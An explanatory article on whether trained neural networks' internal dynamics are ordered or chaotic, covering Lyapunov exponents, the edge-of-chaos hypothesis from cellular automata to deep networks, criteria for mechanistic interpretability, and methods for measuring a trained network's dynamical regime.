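# Whether the internal dynamics of trained neural networks are ordered or chaotic, and whether they can be inspected

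## What do order and chaos mean inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that control how those operations behave. A training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match a large set of examples. The operations produce intermediate results, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the next operation uses. The list at any one moment is the network's internal state, and the way it changes from step to step is the network's internal dynamics.

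Mathematicians and physicists have long studied how small disturbances affect changing systems such as pendulums and the weather. Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state. If the difference between them shrinks from step to step, the dynamics are ordered, and if it grows, they are chaotic. The boundary, where the difference stays roughly the same size, is called the edge of chaos. Which of these describes a system is called its dynamical regime. People who want to check what a neural network is doing would like to know whether its regime makes that easier or harder.

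### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time, say the letters of a novel, and carries its state over from each item to the next. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, write the simplest version as

hₜ = φ(V hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where hₜ is the state after item t and xₜ is the item itself. V and U are matrices (tables) of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ is a simple curve that acts on each number separately. A common choice for φ is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A further matrix turns the state into an output. The weights stay the same from item to item, so the network repeats a single rule.

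A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, works differently. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of the standard design, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text: each position takes a weighted average over others, with weights that depend on how well a "query" computed at one position matches a "key" computed at another. A feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that

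vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). It turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw. That token is added to the text, and all the layers run again.

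### Fixed points, attractors and exponents

The smallest recurrent network has one unit and no input, and it updates its state h by the rule h → tanh(v·h), where v is its only weight. The sequence of states it passes through is called a trajectory. Zero is a fixed point, meaning the update leaves it unchanged. If v = 0.5, each step roughly halves any small departure from zero, and every trajectory converges to zero. Zero is then an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby states move towards. If v = 2, zero is still a fixed point, but each step roughly doubles any small departure from it. Trajectories that start elsewhere approach one of two other fixed points, near +0.96 and −0.96. These two attractors act as a one-bit memory, because the state keeps its initial sign for as long as the network runs.

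The factors 0.5 and 2 are the slopes of the update at zero. For a state made of many numbers, the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each number after the step per unit of change in each number before it. In the recurrent network above, the Jacobian is the weight matrix V with each row scaled by the slope of φ at the current state, so it varies along the trajectory. Replacing the full nonlinear update with the Jacobian is called linearisation, and it is a good approximation close to a given state. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the approximate effect of a small change after all of them.

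The Lyapunov exponent condenses that product into a rate. If a small difference has size δ at the start, then after n steps its size is about δ·e^(λn), where λ is the exponent. Over a fixed number of steps the definition, which Farid (2026) gives in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, is

Λₙ = (1/n) · ln σ(Jₙ ⋯ J₂ J₁)

with σ the largest factor by which the product of Jacobians stretches any direction. This is the finite-time exponent. Letting n grow without limit gives the Lyapunov exponent proper, where the limit exists. Computing either for a real network takes some care, which is a subject of its own.

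If two copies of a system start one millionth apart and the exponent is +0.5 per step, the difference between them reaches size one after ln(1,000,000)/0.5 steps, which is about 28. With an exponent of −0.5, the difference is below one trillionth by then. The starting size has only a weak effect, since a difference a thousand times smaller takes only about 14 more steps to reach size one. The difference cannot keep growing at this rate in a system whose state stays within bounds, and the exponent no longer describes it once the two copies are as far apart as two unrelated states would be.

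A state of N numbers has N exponents, one for each independent direction, and a chaotic system typically stretches some directions while it shrinks others. The sign of the largest exponent determines whether the system is ordered or chaotic. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) applies this test to the layers of networks that mix two activation functions, tanh and Swish. The largest exponent is negative where tanh dominates, positive where Swish dominates, and zero at the critical boundary between them.

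Strictly, chaos requires more than the growth of small differences. Doubling a number at every step also doubles any difference, but the number grows without bound. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) reserves the word for deterministic motion that never repeats and is sensitive to its starting point, and looks for growth together with boundedness. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) uses a working label that requires a positive largest exponent and no detected repeating cycle, and adds that the growth of small differences does not by itself make an attractor chaotic. The logistic map, a one-line model of an animal population, can be ordered or chaotic. Its rule, x → r·x·(1 − x), contains no randomness. At r = 2.8 the value settles near 0.64, with an exponent of about −0.22. At r = 4 it wanders between 0 and 1, never repeating for almost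 every starting value, and its exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, so small differences double at each step on average.

### Recurrent time, depth and generation

An exponent is a rate per step, and neural networks have more than one kind of step. In a recurrent network, the most important step is from one input item to the next (recurrent time). In a transformer, a step can go from one layer to the next within a single run (depth) or from one generated token to the next (generation). Jaca and colleagues call a path across layers "vertical" and a path across generated tokens "horizontal".

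One network can be stable in one of these senses and sensitive in another. Suppose a language model always picks the likeliest token, and we slightly change the vector its last layer outputs. If the same token is still likeliest, the change has no further effect, because only the token is passed to the next step. But if two tokens were nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them, and the two texts then differ by a whole word. So generated texts can diverge even when the layers damp small changes, and generation can settle into repeating a phrase even when the layers amplify them. Calling a model chaotic is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which step is meant.

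The textbook theory is simplest for closed systems, whose present state determines their future. A recurrent network is not closed, because every input item changes its state. While the input keeps varying, the network generally has no resting point, and nearby trajectories, if they converge, converge on a moving path that follows the input. Vogt and colleagues illustrate this by running small tanh networks from ten starting states on the same input sequence. When the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, the network settles into activity that does not depend on the starting state; when it is positive, the spread between the ten runs persists and fluctuates. The exponents remain well defined if the inputs come from a source with steady statistics, and every sequence from that source then has the same stability properties. But the exponents depend on the source as well as the network, so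 a more variable input may change the same network's regime.

Networks have too few layers for long-run notions of order and chaos to apply over depth. Farid puts the range at 6 to about 100 layers. Each layer also has its own weights, so a pass through the network applies a series of different rules once each, and a fixed point of layer 3 need not be one of layer 4. Only finite-time exponents make sense, and even when one is clearly positive, a small difference may stay small. At +0.5 per layer, twelve layers multiply a difference by about 400, which turns one millionth into four ten-thousandths. "Amplifying" is often a more accurate word than "chaotic" for what happens over depth, though much of the literature uses "chaotic".

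During text generation, the state is the entire text so far, which grows by a token at each step and so never returns to an earlier value. When researchers say a model is stuck in a loop, they mean that its recent tokens repeat. Random sampling adds another difficulty, because two runs from the same prompt can diverge by chance, even without sensitivity to small changes. Jaca and colleagues avoid this by treating the model as deterministic and perturbing the prompt's numerical vectors by a small fixed amount. Editing the words would not give them this control over the size of the change.

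### Chaotic training is not chaotic activity

The weights also change step by step during training, and that process can be chaotic. Farid counts training as one of three "clocks" of a language model, alongside depth and generation. Here the state is the full set of weights, and each step is one adjustment by gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

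In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) trained copies of a small handwritten-digit classifier on the same data, starting from weights that differed by at most a hundred-millionth each. At a learning rate of 10, far above usual values, the distance between the copies grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data before levelling off. The average exponent over 50 starting points was about 0.68 per pass. Training reached 90% accuracy soonest at a learning rate of around 7.5, about the rate at which nearly every starting point began to show this growth. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports related behaviour in a three-layer image classifier, where beyond a certain learning rate, properties of the final weights jump erratically in response to small changes in the rate or in the initial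 weights.

Chaotic training affects whether two nearly identical training runs end in the same weights. It doesn't describe the activity of the finished network, which may damp every disturbance. The digit classifier has one hidden layer of 64 units and no recurrence, so after training its activity has hardly any trajectory that could be chaotic. Jiménez-González and colleagues state that they study neither chaotic neurons nor the stability of the path from input to output.

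### What makes a network inspectable

Anyone with a network's weights can read every number in it without understanding how it works. A network is inspectable in a useful sense when a description much smaller than the network reproduces its activity, predicts the effects of interventions and holds across inputs. These requirements come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of networks to work out how they compute. The field typically describes a network in terms of circuits, which are subsets of its components and connections that account for some behaviour. For recurrent computation, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the description may instead consist of trajectories through a state space.

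An explanation needs to be small, because a description as large as the network explains nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that good explanations "compress observations by exploiting regularities in data". It is hard to confirm that an explanation is as small as possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network of six components whose output always equals its second input. One component is enough to produce that output, but a set of three also works and fails if any one of them is removed. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at those three and report a circuit three times larger than necessary. An explanation should also reproduce the network's activity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires the explanation's intermediate values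 to match the network's at each layer, over a whole distribution of inputs, because quite different computations can produce the same final answer. In practice, even circuits that researchers regard as good are incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it describes.

Researchers need interventions because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. They may be able to decode a sentence's grammar from a layer even if later computation ignores it, and they can only find out whether the network uses that information by changing the activity and watching what follows. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a test for explanations that are themselves small causal models. Researchers swap some of the network's internal values for those from another input, make the matching swap in the explanation,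 and compare the outcomes. The claim being tested depends on how many values they swap, since an explanation that survives swaps of a tenth of its variables may fail when half of them change at once. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds pairs in which the circuit that scores better under intervention reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well, apparently because the intervention changes the conditions in which the circuit operates.

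Requiring an explanation to hold across inputs rules out those that fit only the examples studied. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that a finding still holds when the prompt is paraphrased. Hadad and colleagues go further and use verification software to prove that a circuit matches its network, within a set tolerance, over a continuous region of inputs. In their tests on image classifiers, very small changes to the input could make circuits chosen by the usual sampling methods stop matching the network.

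The dynamical regime, like that last result, concerns small changes, which is why it matters to somebody checking an AI system. Barez and colleagues say that watching outputs is not enough to find intentions the outputs conceal, show that a capability is absent, or give guarantees beyond the inputs already tested. In an ordered regime, a result for one input holds at least roughly for very similar inputs, and a slightly wrong description stays slightly wrong. In a chaotic regime, a description that is off by a millionth loses track of the exact state after a few dozen steps at the rate worked out above, though it may still capture the general pattern.

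Whether a network is ordered or chaotic also affects the results of interventions, because an intervention is a disturbance. When researchers disable attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss. As Hu and colleagues point out, the measured effect therefore combines what the component did with how everything downstream responded. Researchers can underestimate a component's importance in a network that damps disturbances and overestimate it in one that amplifies them. Chaos may not prevent interpretation, though, since the logistic map is fully chaotic at r = 4 and a one-line equation describes it completely.

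## Why were networks expected to work near the boundary between order and chaos?

The idea that computation needs a system near the boundary between order and chaos grew out of work on cellular automata in the 1980s. Researchers later applied it to recurrent networks and then to deep ones. Most of the evidence at each stage came from systems whose rules or weights were drawn at random.

### Cellular automata

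A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. The cells all update at once, using a fixed table that gives a cell's next state for every possible pattern of the cell and its neighbours. In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, Langton (1990) asked which tables could support computation, which requires storing information, sending it from place to place, and letting the stored and moving information interact. An automaton that freezes can't send information, and one whose activity looks random can't store it.

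Langton sorted the tables by one number, λ, the fraction of entries that lead to any state other than a chosen "quiescent" one. In one series of examples, he started a ring of 128 four-state cells from a random pattern. At λ = 0.2 the pattern became fixed or repeating within about ten steps. This took about 60 steps at 0.4, almost 1,000 at 0.45 and around 12,000 at 0.5. Above 0.5 the activity looked random for as long as it could be observed, and it began to look random sooner as λ rose. Langton took the long settling times and stronger correlations between cells near the transition as signs that the region could support computation, and he hypothesized that computation tends to emerge there.

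The physicist Norman Packard had already tested a version of this idea in 1988. He used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in a population and recombines and mutates them, to evolve two-state cellular automata that could take a majority vote. All the cells had to end as 1 if more than half started as 1, and as 0 otherwise. The evolved rules clustered near λ = 0.23 and λ = 0.83, close to the two places where that family of automata passes between order and chaos.

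Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment but could not reproduce Packard's result. Only five of the 3,000 rules at the end of their 30 runs lay in the critical regions, compared with about two thirds of Packard's. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"* (1993), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that the new rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57. It suggests that undocumented features of Packard's algorithm, such as regular injections of random rules, had produced the original clusters.

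Mitchell and colleagues also argued that the task itself rules out the critical values of λ. A majority vote treats 0 and 1 alike. A table with many more 0s than 1s will sometimes remove 1s from a pattern that has a majority of them, so a good rule needs λ close to one half. A well-known hand-designed rule that performs the task fairly well has λ of exactly one half. Randomly drawn rules are on average most chaotic at that value, yet this rule settles down in an orderly way. The average behaviour of random rules was therefore a poor guide to a rule designed for a purpose, and the same difficulty arises with trained networks. Mitchell and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the general hypothesis. They had shown that the published experimental support for it didn't hold up, and they complained that nobody had stated it precisely enough to test.

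### Random recurrent networks

The boundary between order and chaos is sharper in random neural networks than in cellular automata. In *Chaos in random neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) studied a recurrent network with random connections and no input. In their theory, which is exact as the number of units goes to infinity, the network is at rest when a gain parameter is low and chaotic once the gain passes a critical value. According to Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, the infinite network goes straight from rest to chaos, and with the usual tanh activation function its largest Lyapunov exponent rises gradually from zero. For activation functions whose slope has a local minimum at zero, Pazó found a discontinuous transition.

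This located the boundary but did not show that networks compute well there. Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported that random networks could perform complex computations on a stream of inputs only near the critical boundary. A companion paper by Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein (2004), *At the Edge of Chaos*, describes how such tests work. Each unit is on or off and takes input from five or ten randomly chosen others. The recurrent weights stay at their random values, and training adjusts only a linear classifier that reads the network's state. In one task, the classifier had to report whether three consecutive past input bits contained an odd number of 1s, at increasing delays. Performance peaked close to the boundary.

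Networks were expected to work near the boundary because of how order and chaos affect memory. In an ordered network, the effect of the starting state dies out, but if the network is too strongly ordered, the effect of older inputs also dies out and the classifier cannot recover them. In a chaotic network, old differences persist, including those from an arbitrary starting state, and the classifier cannot separate them from the signal. Natschläger and colleagues also devised a rule by which each unit scales its incoming weights until flipping one of its K inputs changes its output with probability 1/K, which is the critical condition. Networks that began well inside either regime reached the critical line under this rule, and then did as well as networks placed there by hand.

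These results are good evidence about a fixed random network that has to serve many tasks at once, but weaker evidence about a network whose recurrent weights have been fitted to one task, since training can build in whatever memory that task needs. Networks with gates, which are multiplicative controls on how quickly each unit updates, may also get the benefits of the boundary without careful tuning. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, analysed random gated networks and found that as the gates become more like switches, networks over a wide range of weight strengths approach a state in which small changes along many directions neither grow nor fade.

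### A growth factor for each layer

The theory for depth came in 2016, when Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through a deep network with random weights. Layer l computes

hˡ = Wˡ φ(hˡ⁻¹) + bˡ

where φ is the activation function. The weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer, and the constants in b have variance σ_b².

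Suppose two inputs arrive at a layer almost identical, differing by a small amount uⱼ at unit j. The activation function multiplies that difference by its slope, φ′(hⱼ). Every unit in the next layer then adds up N such differences with random weights. The weights are independent and average zero, so the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared difference in the new layer is σ_w² times the mean of φ′(hⱼ)²uⱼ². In a wide layer the values hⱼ follow a normal distribution, whose variance settles to a constant q* within about four layers. The squared distance between the inputs is therefore multiplied at each layer, on average, by

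χ₁ = σ_w² ∫ [φ′(√q* · z)]² · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz

The integral is the average squared slope of the activation function over the values the units take. The network is ordered below χ₁ = 1 and chaotic above it. Because χ₁ applies to squared distance, the matching Lyapunov exponent per layer is ½ ln χ₁.

In a tanh network without biases, activity shrinks to zero if σ_w is below 1. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so χ₁ is σ_w² and the boundary is at σ_w = 1. Biases push units towards the flat ends of tanh, which lowers the average slope, so the weights must be larger before chaos begins. A formula fitted to the boundary in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (Bukva, de Gier and colleagues, 2023) gives a weight variance σ_w² of about 1.76 when the bias variance is 0.05.

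Small departures of χ₁ from 1 compound quickly. Over 50 layers, the squared distance between two inputs shrinks to about 0.005 of its original value if χ₁ = 0.9 and grows about 117-fold if χ₁ = 1.1, although the exponents are only −0.053 and +0.048 per layer. This holds while the two inputs remain close. Poole and colleagues call the growth "transient chaos" because a feedforward network stops after a fixed number of layers.

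"Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos" argued that chaos helps deep networks represent complicated functions. A random network in the chaotic regime bends a circle of inputs into an increasingly tangled curve, whose total curvature grows exponentially with depth. The paper proved that shallow networks cannot compute such functions efficiently. However, a network that can represent complicated functions may still be impossible to train.

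### Why this limits depth

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) worked out when training fails in *Deep Information Propagation*. Far into the ordered regime, all inputs become nearly the same vector after enough layers, so the last layer cannot distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8. Far into the chaotic regime, two almost identical images of a 3 become as different as images of different digits, so what the network learns from one does not carry over to the other.

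Training relies on a signal passed backwards from the output, which gradient descent uses to calculate how the error depends on the weights of the early layers. In layers of equal width, the squared size of that signal is also multiplied by χ₁ per layer, so it vanishes in the ordered regime and explodes in the chaotic one. The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that the backward pass uses a fresh set of random weights. Gradients measured in random networks 240 layers deep still agreed well with the prediction, except for deviations close to the boundary, which Schoenholz and colleagues attribute mainly to finite width.

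In the ordered regime, the similarity between two inputs approaches its final value over a characteristic depth of ξ = −1/ln χ₁ layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ. This limit is about 57 layers at χ₁ = 0.9, where ξ is about 9.5, and about 600 layers at χ₁ = 0.99. On the boundary ξ is infinite, so in principle a network of any depth can be trained. They observed the factor of six in their experiments but could not explain it.

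Dropout, a common training technique, removes the boundary between order and chaos. It switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so even two copies of the same input come out different. In the experiments, dropping just 1% of units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

The residual update, x → x + f(x), which transformers share with most modern deep networks, makes the transition more gradual. A small difference now reaches the next layer intact, with f's effect on it added. If f has random weights with mean zero, the two parts are uncorrelated on average, so each layer multiplies the squared distance by an average of 1 + χ, where χ is the factor for f alone. Differences no longer die out on average, however small χ is, but they could grow a great deal over many layers. Designers therefore often shrink f at the start of training, which Farid compares to taking smaller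 steps when simulating a differential equation. If f is divided by the square root of the number of layers, the factor in a 50-layer network becomes 1 + χ/50. The 50 layers together then multiply squared distance by about 2.4 when χ = 0.9 and by about 3.0 when χ = 1.1. Without the residual path, the same two values gave 0.005 and 117. This calculation ignores a transformer's attention and normalisation, but it shows why the exact starting point matters much less in a residual network.

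### From random weights to trained ones

The formula for χ₁ assumes that the weights are independent random draws, but as soon as training begins, it changes their size and makes them depend on one another. The theory predicts whether a network can begin to learn, but the trained network may be ordered or chaotic. Schoenholz and colleagues note that their version covers only fully connected networks and fails for some settings of unbounded activation functions such as the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

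Training might still leave a network near where it started, or draw it towards the boundary from elsewhere. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) calls it an open question how training algorithms bring a model to the edge. Bukva and colleagues ask why a network that starts near the boundary should stay there. Neither outcome can be assumed, since Farid found that training made the layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, stretch small changes more than they did before training.

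Starting on the boundary does not guarantee good training either. Bukva and colleagues trained tanh networks with 100 hidden layers from many points along it. At ordinary learning rates, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped once the initial weight variance passed about 2.5, even though χ₁ was 1 throughout. Large weights and biases push most units to the flat ends of tanh, where their outputs are close to −1 or 1 and the gradient is close to zero. Lower learning rates moved the drop to much larger variances but made training slower. They conclude that initialisation at the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for the best training. "Necessary" fits the evidence for very deep plain networks but seems too strong in general, because plain networks shallower than about 6ξ can train when initialised away from the boundary, and the condition itself is different for residual networks.

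The phrase "edge of chaos" has since also been used to describe training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained separate language models to predict the behaviour of different cellular automata, then tested the models on reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Models trained on automata with complex behaviour, near the edge of chaos, did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive ones, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones. The results do not show whether the models themselves were near the edge of chaos. Each automaton's rule has only eight entries, so a network whose layers damp every small disturbance could in principle predict the next step of a chaotic one.

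In neuroscience, the critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate near a transition between order and disorder, where a small stimulus can have widespread effects. Some AI safety researchers have suggested that large language models do something similar, because a short round of further training, or a single prompt, can sometimes change a model's behaviour sharply. Such sensitivity would be expected near a transition, but it has other possible causes. One proposed test is to look for cascades of large activations whose sizes follow a power law, with many small cascades and a few very large ones. Finding them would be suggestive at best, because power laws can also arise in systems far from a transition. Much of the proposal also concerns abrupt changes in the weights during training, and a model could go through those while its finished layers remained ordered.

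## How is a trained network's regime measured?

Formulas for random networks assume infinitely many units, and a real network can be far from their predictions even before training. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, looked for the coupling strength at which chaos begins in random recurrent networks, using a hundred networks of each of several sizes. The infinite-size theory predicts a value of 1. The median was about 4 for networks of 50 units and about 1.1 for networks of 10,000, and many small networks had no chaotic range. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks in which a few random connections are far stronger than the rest. In the infinite-size theory such networks are chaotic at any coupling strength, but the finite ones stayed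 at rest up to a threshold that falls slowly as network size increases.

Training then changes the weights, so researchers have to measure the regime of a particular trained network. The suitable method depends on the kind of step and the size of the state.

### The Lyapunov spectrum of a recurrent network

A finite-time exponent comes from a product of Jacobians, but multiplying them directly works only for a short run. Each multiplication turns every direction towards the one that stretches most. The ratio between the largest and smallest stretching factors grows exponentially, so rounding error soon swamps all but the largest. The standard remedy is the QR method, which makes the directions perpendicular again as it goes. For a network of N units, it works as follows.

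1. Run the network until its state has settled into its typical activity, and discard this warm-up.
2. Take N directions at right angles to one another, each of length one, and write them as the columns of a matrix Q.
3. At each step, update the state, compute the Jacobian there and multiply Q by it. The directions stretch or shrink, and they lean towards one another.
4. Factor the result into a new Q, whose columns are again at right angles and of length one, and a triangular matrix R. This factoring is the QR decomposition. The first diagonal entry of R is the factor by which the first direction stretched. The second is the factor for the second direction, not counting any part of it that now lies along the first, and so on.
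5. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry to a running total for that direction. At the end, divide each total by the number of steps.

The N results are the Lyapunov spectrum, normally listed from largest to smallest. Like the state, Q needs a warm-up, because its columns start in arbitrary directions and take time to align with those that determine the exponents.

The factoring doesn't have to be done at every step. Engelken and colleagues calculate a suitable interval by dividing the logarithm of the largest tolerable ratio between stretching factors by the gap between the largest and smallest exponents. If the exponents run from +0.1 to −1 per step and a ratio of a million is tolerable, the interval is ln(1,000,000)/1.1, or about 12 steps. If the interval is too long, the low end of the spectrum flattens out. They suggest estimating the exponents roughly from a short run with frequent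 factoring, then using that estimate to set the interval for a longer run.

A network that reads input needs the same procedure, applied while it processes that input. Vogt and colleagues ran the network on ten 100-step sequences from the test data, calculated a spectrum for each and averaged the spectra. The estimates had almost stopped changing by the hundredth step. Xie and colleagues also discarded a warm-up and averaged the largest exponent over several random input sequences.

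Engelken and colleagues also ran checks that would suit most studies. They lengthened the run, shortened the factoring interval, started from a different random Q and repeated some calculations at higher numerical precision. They compared the largest exponent with theory for large networks and with the measured separation of two nearby runs. For networks that evolve in continuous time, they also reduced the simulation's time step, since a coarse step produced too many positive exponents. If such a network has no input and does not come to rest, one exponent must be exactly zero, because a small push along its own path neither grows nor fades. Checking for this zero exponent tests the time step. A largest exponent of zero may therefore indicate a regular oscillation rather than the edge of chaos.

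The spectrum also gives an estimate of the attractor's dimension. This is the number of exponents that can be added, from the largest down, before the total falls below zero, plus that total divided by the size of the next exponent. With exponents of 0.5, 0 and −1.5, the first two add up to 0.5, so the dimension is 2 + 0.5/1.5, or about 2.3. Neuroscientists more often use the participation ratio, which is (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances), where the variances are those of the activity along a set of perpendicular directions. The two measures can disagree. For example, a state that travels around a circle has equal variance in two directions and so a participation ratio of 2, but the circle is a curve, with dimension 1. If the curve twisted evenly through ten directions, the ratio would be 10 and the dimension still 1. Engelken and colleagues found that the ratio also depends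 on whether it is calculated from the units' values before or after the activation function.

### The largest stretching factor of a transformer layer

The QR method requires the whole Jacobian, which is small for a recurrent network of a few hundred units. It is much larger for a transformer, whose state includes the vectors of all the tokens because attention mixes them. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 1,536 numbers (the width of the smaller of two models that Jaca and colleagues studied), the state has about 1.5 million numbers and one layer's Jacobian has 2.4 trillion entries. Storing them at two bytes each takes nearly five terabytes.

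Power iteration finds the largest stretching factor, σ, of the Jacobian J without computing the full matrix. It uses automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for training, to multiply vectors by J and by its transpose Jᵀ, which is J with its rows and columns swapped. These operations are called the Jacobian-vector product and the vector-Jacobian product. The method starts with a random vector v of length one, computes u = Jv and then w = Jᵀu, rescales w to length one and uses it as the next v. Repeating these steps turns v toward the direction that J stretches most, and the length of Jv converges to σ.

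Power iteration converges slowly if the second-largest stretching factor is close to the largest. Each round multiplies the second direction's share, relative to the first's, by the square of the ratio of the second factor to the first. If that ratio is 0.9, the share falls to about 12% of its initial value after 10 rounds and to about 0.003% after 50. Farid used 10 rounds and Jaca and colleagues used 50. Stopping early always gives an underestimate, since no direction can stretch by more than the largest factor. Farid had a related problem when measuring the curvature of the training loss, where several of the largest values were close together and changed order at every training step, and power iteration underestimated the largest.

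The largest factor describes the worst case, and a random change may behave quite differently. Suppose a layer acts on 100 directions, stretching one tenfold and shrinking the other 99 to a tenth of their size. Its largest factor is 10, but its mean squared factor is (100 + 99 × 0.01)/100, or about 1.01, so a random change keeps about the same size on average. Jaca and colleagues report both numbers for feed-forward blocks. The growth factor χ₁ in the theory of random networks is a mean squared factor, so it is not directly comparable to σ, the largest factor.

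### From one layer to many

Measuring a network layer by layer can mislead. Suppose one layer has the Jacobian diag(2, 0.5), which doubles a state's first number and halves its second, and the next has diag(0.5, 2), which does the reverse. The second layer undoes the first, so together they change nothing and their exponent is zero. But each layer on its own stretches some direction by 2, an exponent of ln 2 (about +0.69), and adding the two exponents would wrongly imply a combined stretch of 4. That sum would be correct if both Jacobians were diag(2, 0.5), because both layers would stretch the same direction.

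The sum of the layers' separate exponents is therefore only an upper limit. Running power iteration on the whole stack as a single function gives the actual value. Farid divides the logarithm of the stack's largest stretching factor by the sum of the logarithms for the separate layers. The ratio is 1 when each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most, and 0 in the example of cancelling layers. Farid found that the ratio fell during the training of two small Pythia models.

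The other example concerns a single rule applied again and again. Take the matrix

M = (0.5  10)
  (0   0.5)

The matrix M = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] can enlarge a change before shrinking it, even though both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that any change halves at each step. A change of size 1 in the second number becomes (10, 0.5) after one step, about ten times as large. Its size is still 10 after the second step, then falls to 7.5, 5.0, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1 and, at the eighth step, 0.6, when it is first smaller than at the start. M is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other (M has only one eigenvector direction). Non-normal matrices can stretch a change for a while even if it must eventually die out.

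Different measures give exponents of opposite sign for M, and each is correct for what it measures. Power iteration on one step gives a factor of about 10, an exponent of +2.3. In the QR method, started from the two coordinate axes, R is M itself. Both of its diagonal entries are 0.5, so both exponents are −0.69. The finite-time exponent is +2.3 over one step, slightly positive over seven, −0.06 over eight and −0.62 over a hundred. Six layers like M would amplify the change, and twenty would nearly erase it.

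A long-run exponent estimated from a few steps can have the wrong sign. In a recurrent network, the estimate can be checked by extending the run until it levels off. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so its finite-time exponent should be reported with the number of layers it covers. An eigenvalue below 1 is not evidence that a layer damps changes.

Growth in the size of the state itself can also pass for sensitivity. Suppose a layer multiplies its whole input by 3. It triples the difference between any two states, and power iteration gives an exponent of +1.1, but the states are no easier to tell apart relative to their size. This matters in transformers because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, while each block rescales the vector before reading it. Farid's correction subtracts the growth of the state from the growth of the difference:

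relative exponent = ln σ − ln(size of state after layer / size of state before layer)

For the layer that triples everything, it is zero.

### Two runs that start slightly apart

The most direct method, which needs no derivatives, is to run the network twice from slightly different states, record the distance between the runs at each step, and plot its logarithm. A straight rising stretch indicates exponential growth, and its slope estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent.

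The slope of the log distance estimates the exponent only until the distance stops growing. With a true exponent of +0.5 per step, a starting difference of one millionth and a maximum distance of about 1, a line drawn from the start to step 28 has a slope close to 0.5. A line drawn to step 280 has a slope of about 0.05, and one drawn to step 2,800 has a slope of about 0.005, so a strongly chaotic network would appear to be at the edge of chaos. Fitting only the early part of the curve avoids this error. So does shrinking the difference back to its starting size every few steps, adding up the logarithms of the growth in between and dividing by the total number of steps.

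Rounding limits how small the perturbation can be. Large models often run in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number and cannot represent steps finer than about 0.0005 for values between 0.5 and 1. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaca and colleagues found that perturbations below a certain size all led to the same small difference between runs, set by rounding. The perturbation also had to be small enough not to change the first word of the output. They used sizes of 0.00035 and 0.0004, which leaves little margin. Their main evidence that rounding did not dominate is that, in the middle layers, the difference between runs grew in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Two further checks are to repeat the measurement in higher precision and to run the same prompt twice with no perturbation, in which case any difference comes from the hardware or software.

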